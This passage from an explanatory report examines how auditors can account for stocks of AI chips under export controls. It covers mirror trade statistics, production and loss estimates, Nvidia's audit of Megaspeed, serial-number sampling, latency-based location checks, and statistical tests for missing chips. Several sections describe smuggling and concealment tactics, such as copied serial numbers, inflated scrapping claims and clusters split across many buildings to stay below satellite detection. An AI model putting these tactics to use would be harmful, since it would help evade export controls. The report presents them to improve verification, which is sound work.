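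Malaysia has many such factories. In July 2025, its government began to require permits for the export, transshipment and transit of powerful AI chips of US origin. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025) discusses the risk to the country's large server industry. Transit permits could help an auditor because they record a flow that ordinary trade statistics leave out, but they also make the figures before and after July 2025 not quite comparable.

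### Mirror statistics and their innocent gaps

Every legal shipment between two countries should appear twice, once as an export and once as an import. Mirror statistics compare the two records. If country A records exports $X_{AB}$ to country B, and B records imports $M_{AB}$ from A, the mirror gap is

$$G = X_{AB} - M_{AB}$$

In the network ledger, this amounts to recording both ends of an edge.

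The gap is rarely zero, even when the records are honest. Countries usually value exports at the port where the goods leave, and imports at the port where they arrive, including freight and insurance. This makes imports look larger and $G$ negative. For AI hardware the effect should be small, because a rack worth millions of dollars weighs less than two tonnes.

Attribution matters more, because exporting countries record where they think the goods are going, while importing countries usually record where the goods were made. If a server built in Malaysia reaches China through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. Both entries are correct, but the two countries' figures for Malaysia–China trade don't match. Where goods count as made also depends on which trade rule applies. The US ruling on the GB300 rack treats it as Taiwanese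 for trade penalties and as North American for preferential duty.

Trade figures between two countries can look odd because they record products crossing borders. An American company's chip made in Taiwan, for example, is a Taiwanese export. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) starts from this fact to examine why South Korea, one of the world's largest chipmakers, imports more semiconductors from the United States than it exports there.

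### Chips in transit

Goods take time to travel, so the exporter records them first. Let $S(t)$ be the number of chips that have left one country and have not yet appeared in the other's records. If nothing goes astray, the gap measured in chips over a period is the change in this number:

$$G = S(t_1) - S(t_0)$$

When chips leave at a steady rate $r$ and take a time $\tau$ to appear, the number in transit is $S = r\tau$. At 150,000 chips a year and a delay of one month, 12,500 chips are in transit.

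In the first year of a new trade route, $S(t_0)$ is zero, and the two countries' records differ by 12,500 chips. A theft of 12,500 chips would produce the same gap. If trade continues at the same pace, the gap disappears in the second year, because the chips that arrive in January offset those still in transit at the end of December. If trade then doubles to 300,000 chips a year, 25,000 are in transit at the end of the year and the gap is again 12,500. A collapse in trade produces a gap of the opposite sign.

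Chips can also be delayed on land, where they may clear customs and then sit in a warehouse while builders finish the data centre. If inspectors count only installed chips, a month in a warehouse has the same effect on the national ledger as a month at sea. In the worked example, it would account for 12,500 of the 30,000 chips that seemed to be missing, without any wrongdoing.

An auditor can distinguish a delay from steady theft by adding up the gaps over several years. At a constant rate of trade, a delay leaves the running total at 12,500 chips, while the theft of 12,500 chips every year makes it grow by that amount each year. An auditor who can't wait that long can match individual shipments or count the goods in transit on the day the books close, but both methods require access to the shipping companies' records.

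### Fisman and Wei's missing imports

Economists have found a way to extract evidence from mirror gaps despite this noise. The best-known example is Fisman and Wei (2004). *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* compares Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product, for 1998, the first year in which a single Chinese tariff schedule applied all year. The comparison covers the 1,663 products left after excluding those with missing data, inconsistent tax rates or hardly any direct trade.

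The gap for each product is the logarithm of Hong Kong's figure minus the logarithm of China's. A regression of this gap on the Chinese tax rate (tariff plus value-added tax) gave a coefficient of 2.93, meaning the gap was about 3% larger when the tax rate was one percentage point higher.

Comparing total trade figures for Hong Kong and China would have missed this evasion. Much of Hong Kong's trade consists of goods from elsewhere, and its indirect exports to China in the sample were more than five times its direct ones. Chinese customs sometimes mistook these goods for Hong Kong's own, so the average gap was negative, as if China had imported more than Hong Kong had sent. Fisman and Wei could still detect evasion because the same tax applied whether the goods came directly or indirectly, so there was no reason for this confusion to be worse for highly taxed products.

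The method also indicated how importers evaded the tax. For products taxed at the same rate, the gap was larger when similar products had lower rates, as one would expect if importers declared highly taxed goods as lower-taxed ones. In 1996, for example, tax rates within narrow furniture categories differed by an average of 20 percentage points, and the gap was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed types. After China made the rates uniform in 1997, the difference fell to about 3%. A comparison of quantities instead of values found no significant sign that importers under-reported the total amount of goods.

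For AI chips, the motive is an export ban instead of a tax, but the same logic could apply. An auditor would check whether the mirror gap is larger for codes that contain restricted chips, and whether it grew after the restrictions began. This test would be much weaker than Fisman and Wei's, which covered 1,663 products and 42 tax rates. Restricted chips fall into a handful of codes, which they share with unrestricted goods, and the rules change while trade is growing very fast for other reasons. Even Fisman and Wei's regression on individual products fitted poorly, and averaging the gap within each tax rate still left more than 70% of the variation unexplained.

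### Servers from Malaysia to China

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) applies mirror statistics to AI hardware. For 2024 and 2025 together, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, $3.2 billion more than the $0.6 billion of exports that Malaysia recorded.

The Malaysian gap is in the direction expected from smuggling, which is the opposite of the one tax evasion produces. An importer who evades tariffs hides goods from customs in the receiving country, so recorded imports are too low. Someone who breaks an export ban has more reason to hide goods from customs in the sending country, so recorded exports are too low.

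Some innocent explanations fail. Freight and insurance also make the gap negative, but they would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers Malaysia recorded. A transit delay would make the gap positive when trade is growing, because goods in transit have been counted as exports but not yet as imports.

Attribution is a better explanation for the gap. Malaysia builds many servers, and it may have recorded those that reached China through Hong Kong or Singapore as exports to those hubs. An auditor can check whether Malaysia recorded enough server exports to the hubs to cover $3.2 billion, and whether the hubs sent them on. Tariff codes could also explain part of the gap. Exporters declared servers as parts in some of the shipments that Malaysian officers have intercepted, including one described in Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with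 AI chips* (2026). If exporters did the same here, part of the gap should reappear with the opposite sign under the codes for parts.

Another uncertainty is that the "servers" category includes machines with no AI accelerators. A gap of this size is good evidence that the records for this route are wrong or incomplete, and a good reason to inspect the route, but it does not by itself give the number of restricted chips that entered China.

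### Production and its bottlenecks

The production term is zero for most countries, including ones with large server factories, because they have no plant that makes AI chips. A factory that puts eight imported accelerators into a server hasn't made any accelerators, so an auditor who entered its output as production would count the same chips twice.

Where production does exist, the maker's own figures may be secret or false, so analysts bound it from the inputs. An AI accelerator needs one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, cut from a wafer. It also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the dies with data quickly enough, and an advanced packaging step that joins the dies and the memory. If a factory has $G$ working dies and each chip needs $g$, packaging lines that can complete $K$ chips, and $H$ memory stacks with $h$ per chip, then

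$$B \leq \min\left(\frac{G}{g},\; K,\; \frac{H}{h}\right)$$

In a hypothetical example, a maker has 600,000 working dies, enough for 300,000 chips at two dies each. Its packaging lines can complete 250,000 chips, but its 1.2 million memory stacks are enough for only 150,000 at eight stacks each. Output can't exceed 150,000 chips, and a better estimate of the number of dies would not change this limit. If the maker also had 400,000 stacks left over from earlier years, the limit would rise to 200,000. Auditors therefore need a separate ledger for the scarcest input that includes its opening stock.

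Epoch AI tracks three inputs to the leading designers' chips: TSMC's most advanced logic wafers, its CoWoS packaging (the process that joins dies and memory in most high-end accelerators), and HBM. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that this involves converting chip volumes into the components they would have used. The results can show that a sales figure is impossible, for instance because it would have required more packaging than TSMC can do, but they can't confirm that a possible figure is correct, since the component figures come partly from the sales estimate.

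The bottlenecks are useful because there are so few suppliers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the narrow supply chain as one reason to track chips instead of searching for hidden data centres. This advantage is smaller in China because Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips, relies on domestic plants that foreign analysts can't inspect.

Estimates of Huawei's output differ. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 production at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in compute, and suggests the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate for 2026 equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the United States' total of about 6.89 million.

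These shares are small, but we need the number of Ascend chips for the ledger. Hudson says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. If that ratio applies to the B300, the range corresponds to between 310,000 Ascend chips (62,000 times five) and 1.28 million (160,000 times eight). For comparison, US officials estimated in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 AI chips that year.

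A chip ledger for all of China would thus have an uncertainty of nearly a million chips in a single term. Separate ledgers for each model avoid most of this uncertainty, because Huawei does not make Nvidia chips. The production term for H100s in China is zero, however many Ascends Huawei's suppliers make.

### Failure, retirement and unverified scrapping

Losses are the least documented entry. Operators know which chips they have replaced, but few publish the figures, and "failure" can mean anything from a crash that a restart fixes to a burnt-out board.

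*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives unusually detailed failure counts for 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 unexpected interruptions, and faults in their high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. If each interruption had destroyed a different chip, 1.3% of the chips would have been lost in 54 days, or about 9% in a year at the same rate. The true rate of permanent loss was probably much lower, since technicians can repair some faults and one bad chip can interrupt a job more than once.

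Companies spread the cost of a server in their accounts over a service life they choose. In 2025, Amazon shortened this period for some servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. These periods are forecasts of when the equipment will stop being worth running, and they give little indication of when it will stop working. An operator may well sell a chip it retires, and the chip then stays in the national stock or becomes an export.

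Old age should currently account for few losses. If capacity had grown 2.6-fold every year, as it did in the year Epoch AI measured, equipment more than five years old would make up less than 1% of total capacity. A company that reports scrapping much of a two-year-old fleet needs an explanation other than age.

The range of believable failure rates is still wide enough to hide thousands of diverted chips. The invented country had 200,000 chips at the start of the year and around 300,000 at the end, for an average of about 250,000. A loss rate of 1% would be 2,500 chips, and 9% would be 22,500. An owner who lost 1% could report 9%, sell the other 20,000 chips abroad, and cite Meta's figures to defend the reported rate.

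Scrapping is also a convenient false explanation for missing chips because no second party has to confirm that a chip was destroyed. A false export record, by contrast, can conflict with the records of the country that should have received the goods. Even if a chip was scrapped, the evidence would be gone by the time an inspector arrived.

Warranty claims offer a partial check on reported losses. Accelerators are expensive, so an owner whose chip fails early will normally ask the supplier for a replacement, which gives the supplier its own record of the failure, usually with a serial number. If a company reports 5,000 dead chips from last year's deliveries and the supplier has records of only 300, the auditor should ask to see the other 4,700. A faulty board that goes back to Taiwan is also an export, and its replacement is an import. If the owner has already written off the faulty board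 as a loss, recording the export subtracts it a second time.

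## Counting the chips inside the border

The closing stock is the only entry in the ledger that an inspector can check in person. Imports, production and losses happened in the past, so the auditor has to rely on records of them. The best-documented attempt to count a large owner's chips is Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that buys Nvidia hardware and rents it out, partly to Chinese firms.

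### Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed

Megaspeed's ledger is unusually simple because the company started in 2023, so its opening stock is zero. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited by Thairath Online. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Assuming no exports or losses, the residual is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of recorded imports.

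Accounts differ on what those 50,000 chips are. Grunewald describes them as chips that Nvidia looked for and could not find, which would mean that more than a third of the known chips were missing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarises Bloomberg's reporting as saying that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners (the firms that build its chips into servers) had sold to Megaspeed, and that this count was 50,000 too low. In that case, Nvidia's list may have been incomplete, and inspectors who found every chip on it would have learned nothing about the other 50,000.

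A breakdown by chip model would help settle this. More than half of the imports were Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, so fewer than 68,000 were older models. Any 86,000 of the imported chips must therefore include at least 18,000 Blackwells. But Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centres, according to a report republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. If both figures are right, the 86,000 included many chips in warehouses, or chips Nvidia knew about only from paperwork.

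Timing could explain part of the gap. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, according to the Malaysian trade records that Stanciuc cites. If the 136,000 includes that batch, and the batch arrived after Nvidia's teams had finished, about 32,000 chips remain unexplained. The batch was also imported five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed, in June 2025. Nvidia's spokesman said the Commerce Department had since allowed parts and replacement components.

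Nvidia says the chips are accounted for. It told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything where it should be, and in December that it had visited more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one". Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the extra warehouses. It told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed servers, and Nvidia declined to comment on this to Bloomberg.

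An operator that leases a hall to an intermediary might not know whose servers are inside, so those two denials don't prove that the report was false. They do show why the auditor should be independent, since Nvidia was checking whether its own customer had broken the law with Nvidia products.

### The December 2026 testimony

The US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025, US agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site check of the company. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the statement announces no charges against Megaspeed. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put the company and six affiliates on its Entity List in November 2026 over suspected diversion to China. The listing restricts their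 access to US technology.

Huang's defence of Megaspeed weakened in the first week of December. On Tuesday he told two House committees in writing that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had not diverted chips to China. In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) for the Senate Banking Committee on Thursday, he wrote instead, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that a finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the second version, which covers only what Huang believed.

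At the hearing, Huang said he now believes that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). He still maintained that Nvidia's immediate partners, including Megaspeed, were not diverting them. Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026).

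When senators pressed him, Huang added that Megaspeed had boxes of chips it had not yet installed, and that Nvidia's staff felt Megaspeed was reluctant to show them some of these, Malaysiakini reports. In response, Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-ship list. The joint statement dates a "no sell" listing to June 2025, so this probably happened before the late-2025 audit. Closed boxes are a serious problem for a count because the inspector has to open them or take the owner's word for what is inside.

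Senator Elizabeth Warren called the claim to have counted every chip a lie, because Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (transcript in Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). The reports behind her remarks concern a data centre linked to Alice Huang, where two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips (Bloomberg, 2026, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*). One of the firms, Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 rack there as security for a loan. Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

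The rack is good evidence that restricted chips reached Shanghai. It is weaker evidence against Nvidia's count, because the rack may never have belonged to Megaspeed or may have moved after the count.

Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling and says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census with published totals for each model and site could answer most of the questions above. Its value would depend on who supplied the list of chips and whether the people counting could open every box.

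### How many chips an inspector needs to see

Outsiders could also test the claim that all 136,000 chips are there by checking a sample. With a list of serial numbers, inspectors can pick a few at random and ask to see those chips.

Suppose the list has $N$ chips, $d$ of them are missing, and the inspectors draw $n$. The first missing chip escapes notice if it is among the $N-n$ chips that they did not draw, which has probability $1-n/N$. If it escapes, one chip fewer is left to consider, and the second escapes with probability $1-n/(N-1)$. This continues until the last missing chip, for which the denominator is $N-d+1$. The average denominator is $N-(d-1)/2$, and using it in every factor gives a good approximation to the probability $\beta$ that all the missing chips escape:

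$$\beta \approx \left(1-\frac{n}{N-\frac{d-1}{2}}\right)^{d}$$

Solving for the sample size gives

$$n \approx \left(N-\frac{d-1}{2}\right)\left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the risk of missing the problem that the inspectors are willing to accept. The table uses 5% and Megaspeed's 136,000 chips.

| Chips missing | Serial numbers to check |
|---:|---:|
| 50,000 | 7 |
| 13,600 | 29 |
| 1,360 | 298 |
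| 136 | 2,962 |
| 72 (one large rack) | 5,541 |
| 1 | 129,200 |

If 50,000 chips were missing, each draw would have a 37% chance of hitting one, and seven draws would have only about a 4% chance of finding none. Cutting the accepted risk of overlooking the loss from 5% to 1% raises the sample from seven draws to only 11. Small losses are much harder to find. To be 95% sure of noticing a single missing chip, inspectors would have to check 95% of the list.

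The table also shows that if inspectors ask for 298 random chips and see all of them, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1,360 are missing. Inspectors can therefore test Nvidia's claim to have identified substantially all of the chips by checking only about 300.

Seven draws can show that chips are missing, but they are too few to estimate precisely how many. If 37% of the chips are missing, a sample of 1,000 would give an estimate within about 4,000 of the number missing, at 95% confidence.

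Inspectors' travel falls by a smaller factor than the number of chips they check. If all 136,000 chips were in racks of 72, there would be about 1,890 racks. Checking 2,962 random serial numbers would send inspectors to roughly 1,500 of those racks, and checking seven would send them to at most seven.

### When the sample can mislead

These figures hold only if the list is complete. If Nvidia's list had 86,000 chips and Megaspeed had 136,000, no sample from the list could include any of the other 50,000. Inspectors should build the list from records the owner does not control, such as customs declarations and server makers' invoices, and compare these records before drawing the sample.

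The draw must also be random. An owner who chooses which boxes to open, or who knows the chosen serial numbers a week ahead, can make sure those chips are there. Inspectors should pick the numbers themselves on arrival and count as missing any chip the owner refuses to show. Under that rule, Megaspeed's reluctance to open some of its boxes would have been recorded as a number of missing chips.

Inspectors must also check that the items are authentic. Some buyers copied the serial numbers of Super Micro servers and attached them to other machines, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*. An inspector who reads only the label would accept such a machine, or a dummy server with no working chips.

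Even a perfect count is accurate only for the day of the inspection. Smugglers reportedly installed Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, waited for the server suppliers to inspect them, and then dismantled the machines and shipped them to China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays this account from The Information, which cited unnamed sources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* has inspectors leave security cameras behind after counting the chips, so that declared chips can't be removed unnoticed. Surprise repeat visits would also help, because smugglers couldn't be sure that the inspections were over.

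### Totals and serial numbers

Serial numbers reveal swapped chips that a total misses, and they can also reveal chips that move during an inspection. If inspectors visit eight sites in turn, the owner can truck 10,000 chips from the first site to the last before the inspectors arrive there, and the grand total will be 10,000 too high. Inspectors who record serial numbers would notice that they had counted the same chips twice. If they record only totals, they would have to visit all eight sites on the same day to avoid this error.

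A registry of serial numbers also lets investigators trace a chip that turns up in the wrong place. After the reports from Shanghai, a spokesman for Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers around Nvidia's processors, said the company had shipped the server to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). That narrows the search to what happened after the shipment. If every later owner also had to register, an investigator could look up the server's last registered owner and check whether Megaspeed had imported it.

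*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that seven include a registry of chip locations.

Inspectors can spot a copied serial number if they see it on both machines, but a smuggler would keep the real server in China, where no inspector visits, and leave the copy in Malaysia. TweakTown also mentions smugglers who changed the serial number in the server's operating system, so reading the number by software is no more reliable than reading the label. It is better to have the chip prove its identity with a secret key stored in its hardware, which is also the basis for checking its location remotely.

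### Checking location from a distance

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and receives the reply after a time $t$, the chip can't be further away than

$$r_{\max} = \frac{vt}{2}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the signal, and the division by two is there because the message travels both ways. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. Several servers in different places give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap.

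The chip signs each reply with its private key, which shows that the reply came from that chip and not another computer nearby. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light in fibre. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close, as long as the key is still inside it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies the key as the main weakness, because anyone who extracts it can put it in a computer in Malaysia and answer on behalf of a chip in Shanghai.

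A nearby chip can be slow to reply, because network traffic often takes indirect routes and waits in queues. A chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 60 milliseconds to answer a server in the same city, which would place it only within 6,000 kilometres, a range that includes Shanghai. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply can narrow that range.

The method is also too coarse for some borders. A circle with a radius of 500 kilometres around Kuala Lumpur includes Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds to show that a chip had not crossed the border.

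Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed and deployed its own software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect and prevent smuggling, and added that no company could stop smuggling alone. When Nvidia first described its location software in December 2025, it was optional, customers installed it themselves, and it estimated location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Because customers can decline the software, it will mostly report on honest ones. It can still reduce the number of sites inspectors need to visit by confirming where those customers' chips are.

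Delay tests and vendor software can't locate chips that are switched off or disconnected from the internet, so they can't distinguish boxed chips in a warehouse from smuggled chips that their new owner keeps offline. A monitoring system would have received no replies from Megaspeed's 50,000 disputed chips whether they were all in boxes or all offline in China. An auditor could require each registered chip to report within, say, three months of delivery and inspect the ones that don't. Delay tests and vendor software also don't show who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese firm rents would pass.

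The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have location verification before export. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that someone had moved a chip to an unauthorised place or tampered with it. The verification requirement would cover only future exports, so chips already abroad would still need physical counts.

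The Chip Security Act appeared to still be a bill in early December 2026. At Huang's hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said the annual defence authorisation act should include export-control bills from several senators. He named Senators McCormick, Banks and Ricketts but not their bills, so the Chip Security Act's chances are unclear. Warren said Huang had successfully lobbied against export-control provisions in the previous year's defence bill.

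### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Registries and location checks help with recorded chips. Chips smuggled into a secret data centre leave no residual, so inspectors have to search for the building.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, study how well this search works as the building gets smaller. They divide enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored owners, and finding existing hidden chips. They conclude that finding hidden chips becomes impractical first.

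Analysts know the location of only a small share of AI chips. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites that house about 3 million chips, or 15% of an estimated 20.2 million worldwide. The catalogue includes only very large sites that Epoch AI could verify from public sources, so a wider search would find more. Epoch AI has traced far more chips, 15.7 million, to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to small and unknown owners.

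Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these 4.5 million chips too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Applying the chip ledger to the whole world, they treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose because a 5% error in the 20.2 million would be a million chips. It also assumes that known owners keep their chips where they say they do, and Megaspeed shows that knowing a chip's owner does not establish where it is.

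Satellites can find large data centres mainly because of their cooling equipment. All the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is usually outdoors. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this sign fades as the site shrinks:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
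| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 2,000 square metres of floor. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of cooling towers beside such a small building looks unusual. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive appearance.

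The limit of about 10 megawatts comes from a test that Joshua Clymer ran in 2025 on a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

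A fixed limit in megawatts also allows more compute with each generation of chips. Nvidia's newer racks draw a little over 100 kilowatts for 72 GPUs, so 10 megawatts can power up to about 7,000 GPUs. Each is more than twice as fast as an H100, so together they equal around 15,000 H100s.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, which distinguishes them from most commercial buildings but not from smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every site above 10 megawatts, but could hardly visit every site above 0.1. They would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a state hiding a data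 centre would not offer.

Power figures are more useful for testing whether declared chips could be where the owner says. Grunewald gives the example of OBON, a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. An auditor told that the servers were running in Thailand could ask which site had that much spare power.

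An owner who wants to hide chips can exploit the size limit by splitting them among many buildings. At about one kilowatt each, 50,000 H100s in a single building would draw 50 megawatts, and satellites would probably detect it. The same chips spread across 50 buildings would draw one megawatt per building and probably escape detection. Splitting a cluster used to make it much less useful for training large models, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that advances in distributed training will let many data centres act as one. It gives this as one reason to track chips instead of searching for buildings.

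Some proposed rules set thresholds far below what any of these methods can detect. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require monitoring for clusters above the equivalent of 16 H100s, which draw about 16 kilowatts. Even at much larger sizes, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner works to conceal it, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

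Whistleblowers might reveal such sites, since someone has to build and run them, but small sites need few staff. Inspectors could make the search easier by tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored building. Hidden sites could then receive no new chips, so inspectors would have to search only once, for sites that existed when the agreement began.

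## How large an imbalance must be before it is evidence

In the worked example, the records implied 30,000 more chips than inspectors found. Nuclear inspectors find similar gaps whenever they audit a plant that processes uranium or plutonium. They estimate how large a gap honest error would usually produce, and investigate if the actual gap is much larger.

### Material unaccounted for

The residual $R$ of the chip ledger corresponds to "material unaccounted for" (MUF), a term used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons.

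The standard deviation of MUF measures how far from zero honest errors typically push it. When the errors in the six entries are independent, their squares add:

$$\sigma_R^2 = \sigma_{N_0}^2 + \sigma_M^2 + \sigma_X^2 + \sigma_B^2 + \sigma_L^2 + \sigma_{N_1}^2$$

Every term has a plus sign, even those for exports and losses, because an error in a subtracted quantity adds as much uncertainty as an error in an added one.

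An inspector's two possible errors are a false alarm, which signals diversion when there was none, and a missed alarm, which is a real diversion that goes unnoticed. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023), a study of monitoring reactors through the neutrinos they emit, uses these terms. The detection probability is one minus the probability of a missed alarm.

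Inspectors also need to decide how much missing material matters. The IAEA's significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, argues that this is about eight times too high. He also points out that the IAEA's advisers proposed their numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines. Those goals included a detection probability of 90 to 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, according to Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

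### Testing the 30,000-chip residual

Suppose the auditor estimates the following standard errors for the invented country. They are smaller than those in the reconciliation example, which combine to 20,000 chips.

| Entry | Standard error | Square (millions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opening stock | 4,000 | 16.0 |
| Imports | 4,500 | 20.3 |
| Exports | 2,000 | 4.0 |
| Production | 2,000 | 4.0 |
| Losses | 3,000 | 9.0 |
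| Closing stock | 5,800 | 33.6 |
| **Combined** | **9,300** | **86.9** |

The residual of 30,000 is about 3.2 times the combined error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest country would have a residual this large about one year in 1,500.

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor sets the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or 15,300 chips. To be 95% sure of setting it off, a theft has to be large enough that bad luck pulls the residual back below 15,300 only 5% of the time. That takes another 1.645 standard deviations, so the smallest loss the ledger can reliably detect is

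$$(1.645+1.645)\,\sigma_R = 3.29 \times 9{,}300 \approx 30{,}700$$

(The last figure uses the unrounded error of 9,321.) Smaller thefts sometimes set off the alarm too:

| Chips stolen | Chance of an alarm |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 15,300 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 69% |
| 30,700 | 95% |

A residual of 30,000 passes the test, because the auditor should compare it with 15,300. The figure of 30,700 describes how good the ledger is before anyone has looked at the result.

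These numbers depend heavily on the quality of the records. If the auditor had to infer imports from trade values, with an error of 43,000 chips, the smallest reliably detectable loss would be about 144,000 chips, nearly as many as the 150,000 the country imported.

Lyman thinks that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airport security does, in return for better detection. For the chip ledger, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% lowers the smallest detectable loss only from 30,700 to 23,200, and the auditor would then investigate one in five honest countries every year.

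An alarm is also weaker evidence than "95%" suggests. If two of 100 countries like this one have each lost 30,700 chips, the test will on average detect 1.9 of the two losses and raise false alarms in 4.9 of the other 98 countries, so only 28% of the alarms will be real. A residual of 30,000 is much stronger evidence than an alarm alone, because it is about 180 times as likely after a loss of 30,700 as after no loss. If the auditor initially put the probability of such a loss at 2%, it should now be nearly 80%, which is a good reason to send inspectors but probably not enough to accuse a government.

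### Errors that move together

So far we have assumed that the six errors are uncorrelated. If two of them have correlation $\rho$, the sum of squares gains $2\rho\sigma_a\sigma_b$ when their entries have the same sign in the ledger, and loses that amount when they have opposite signs.

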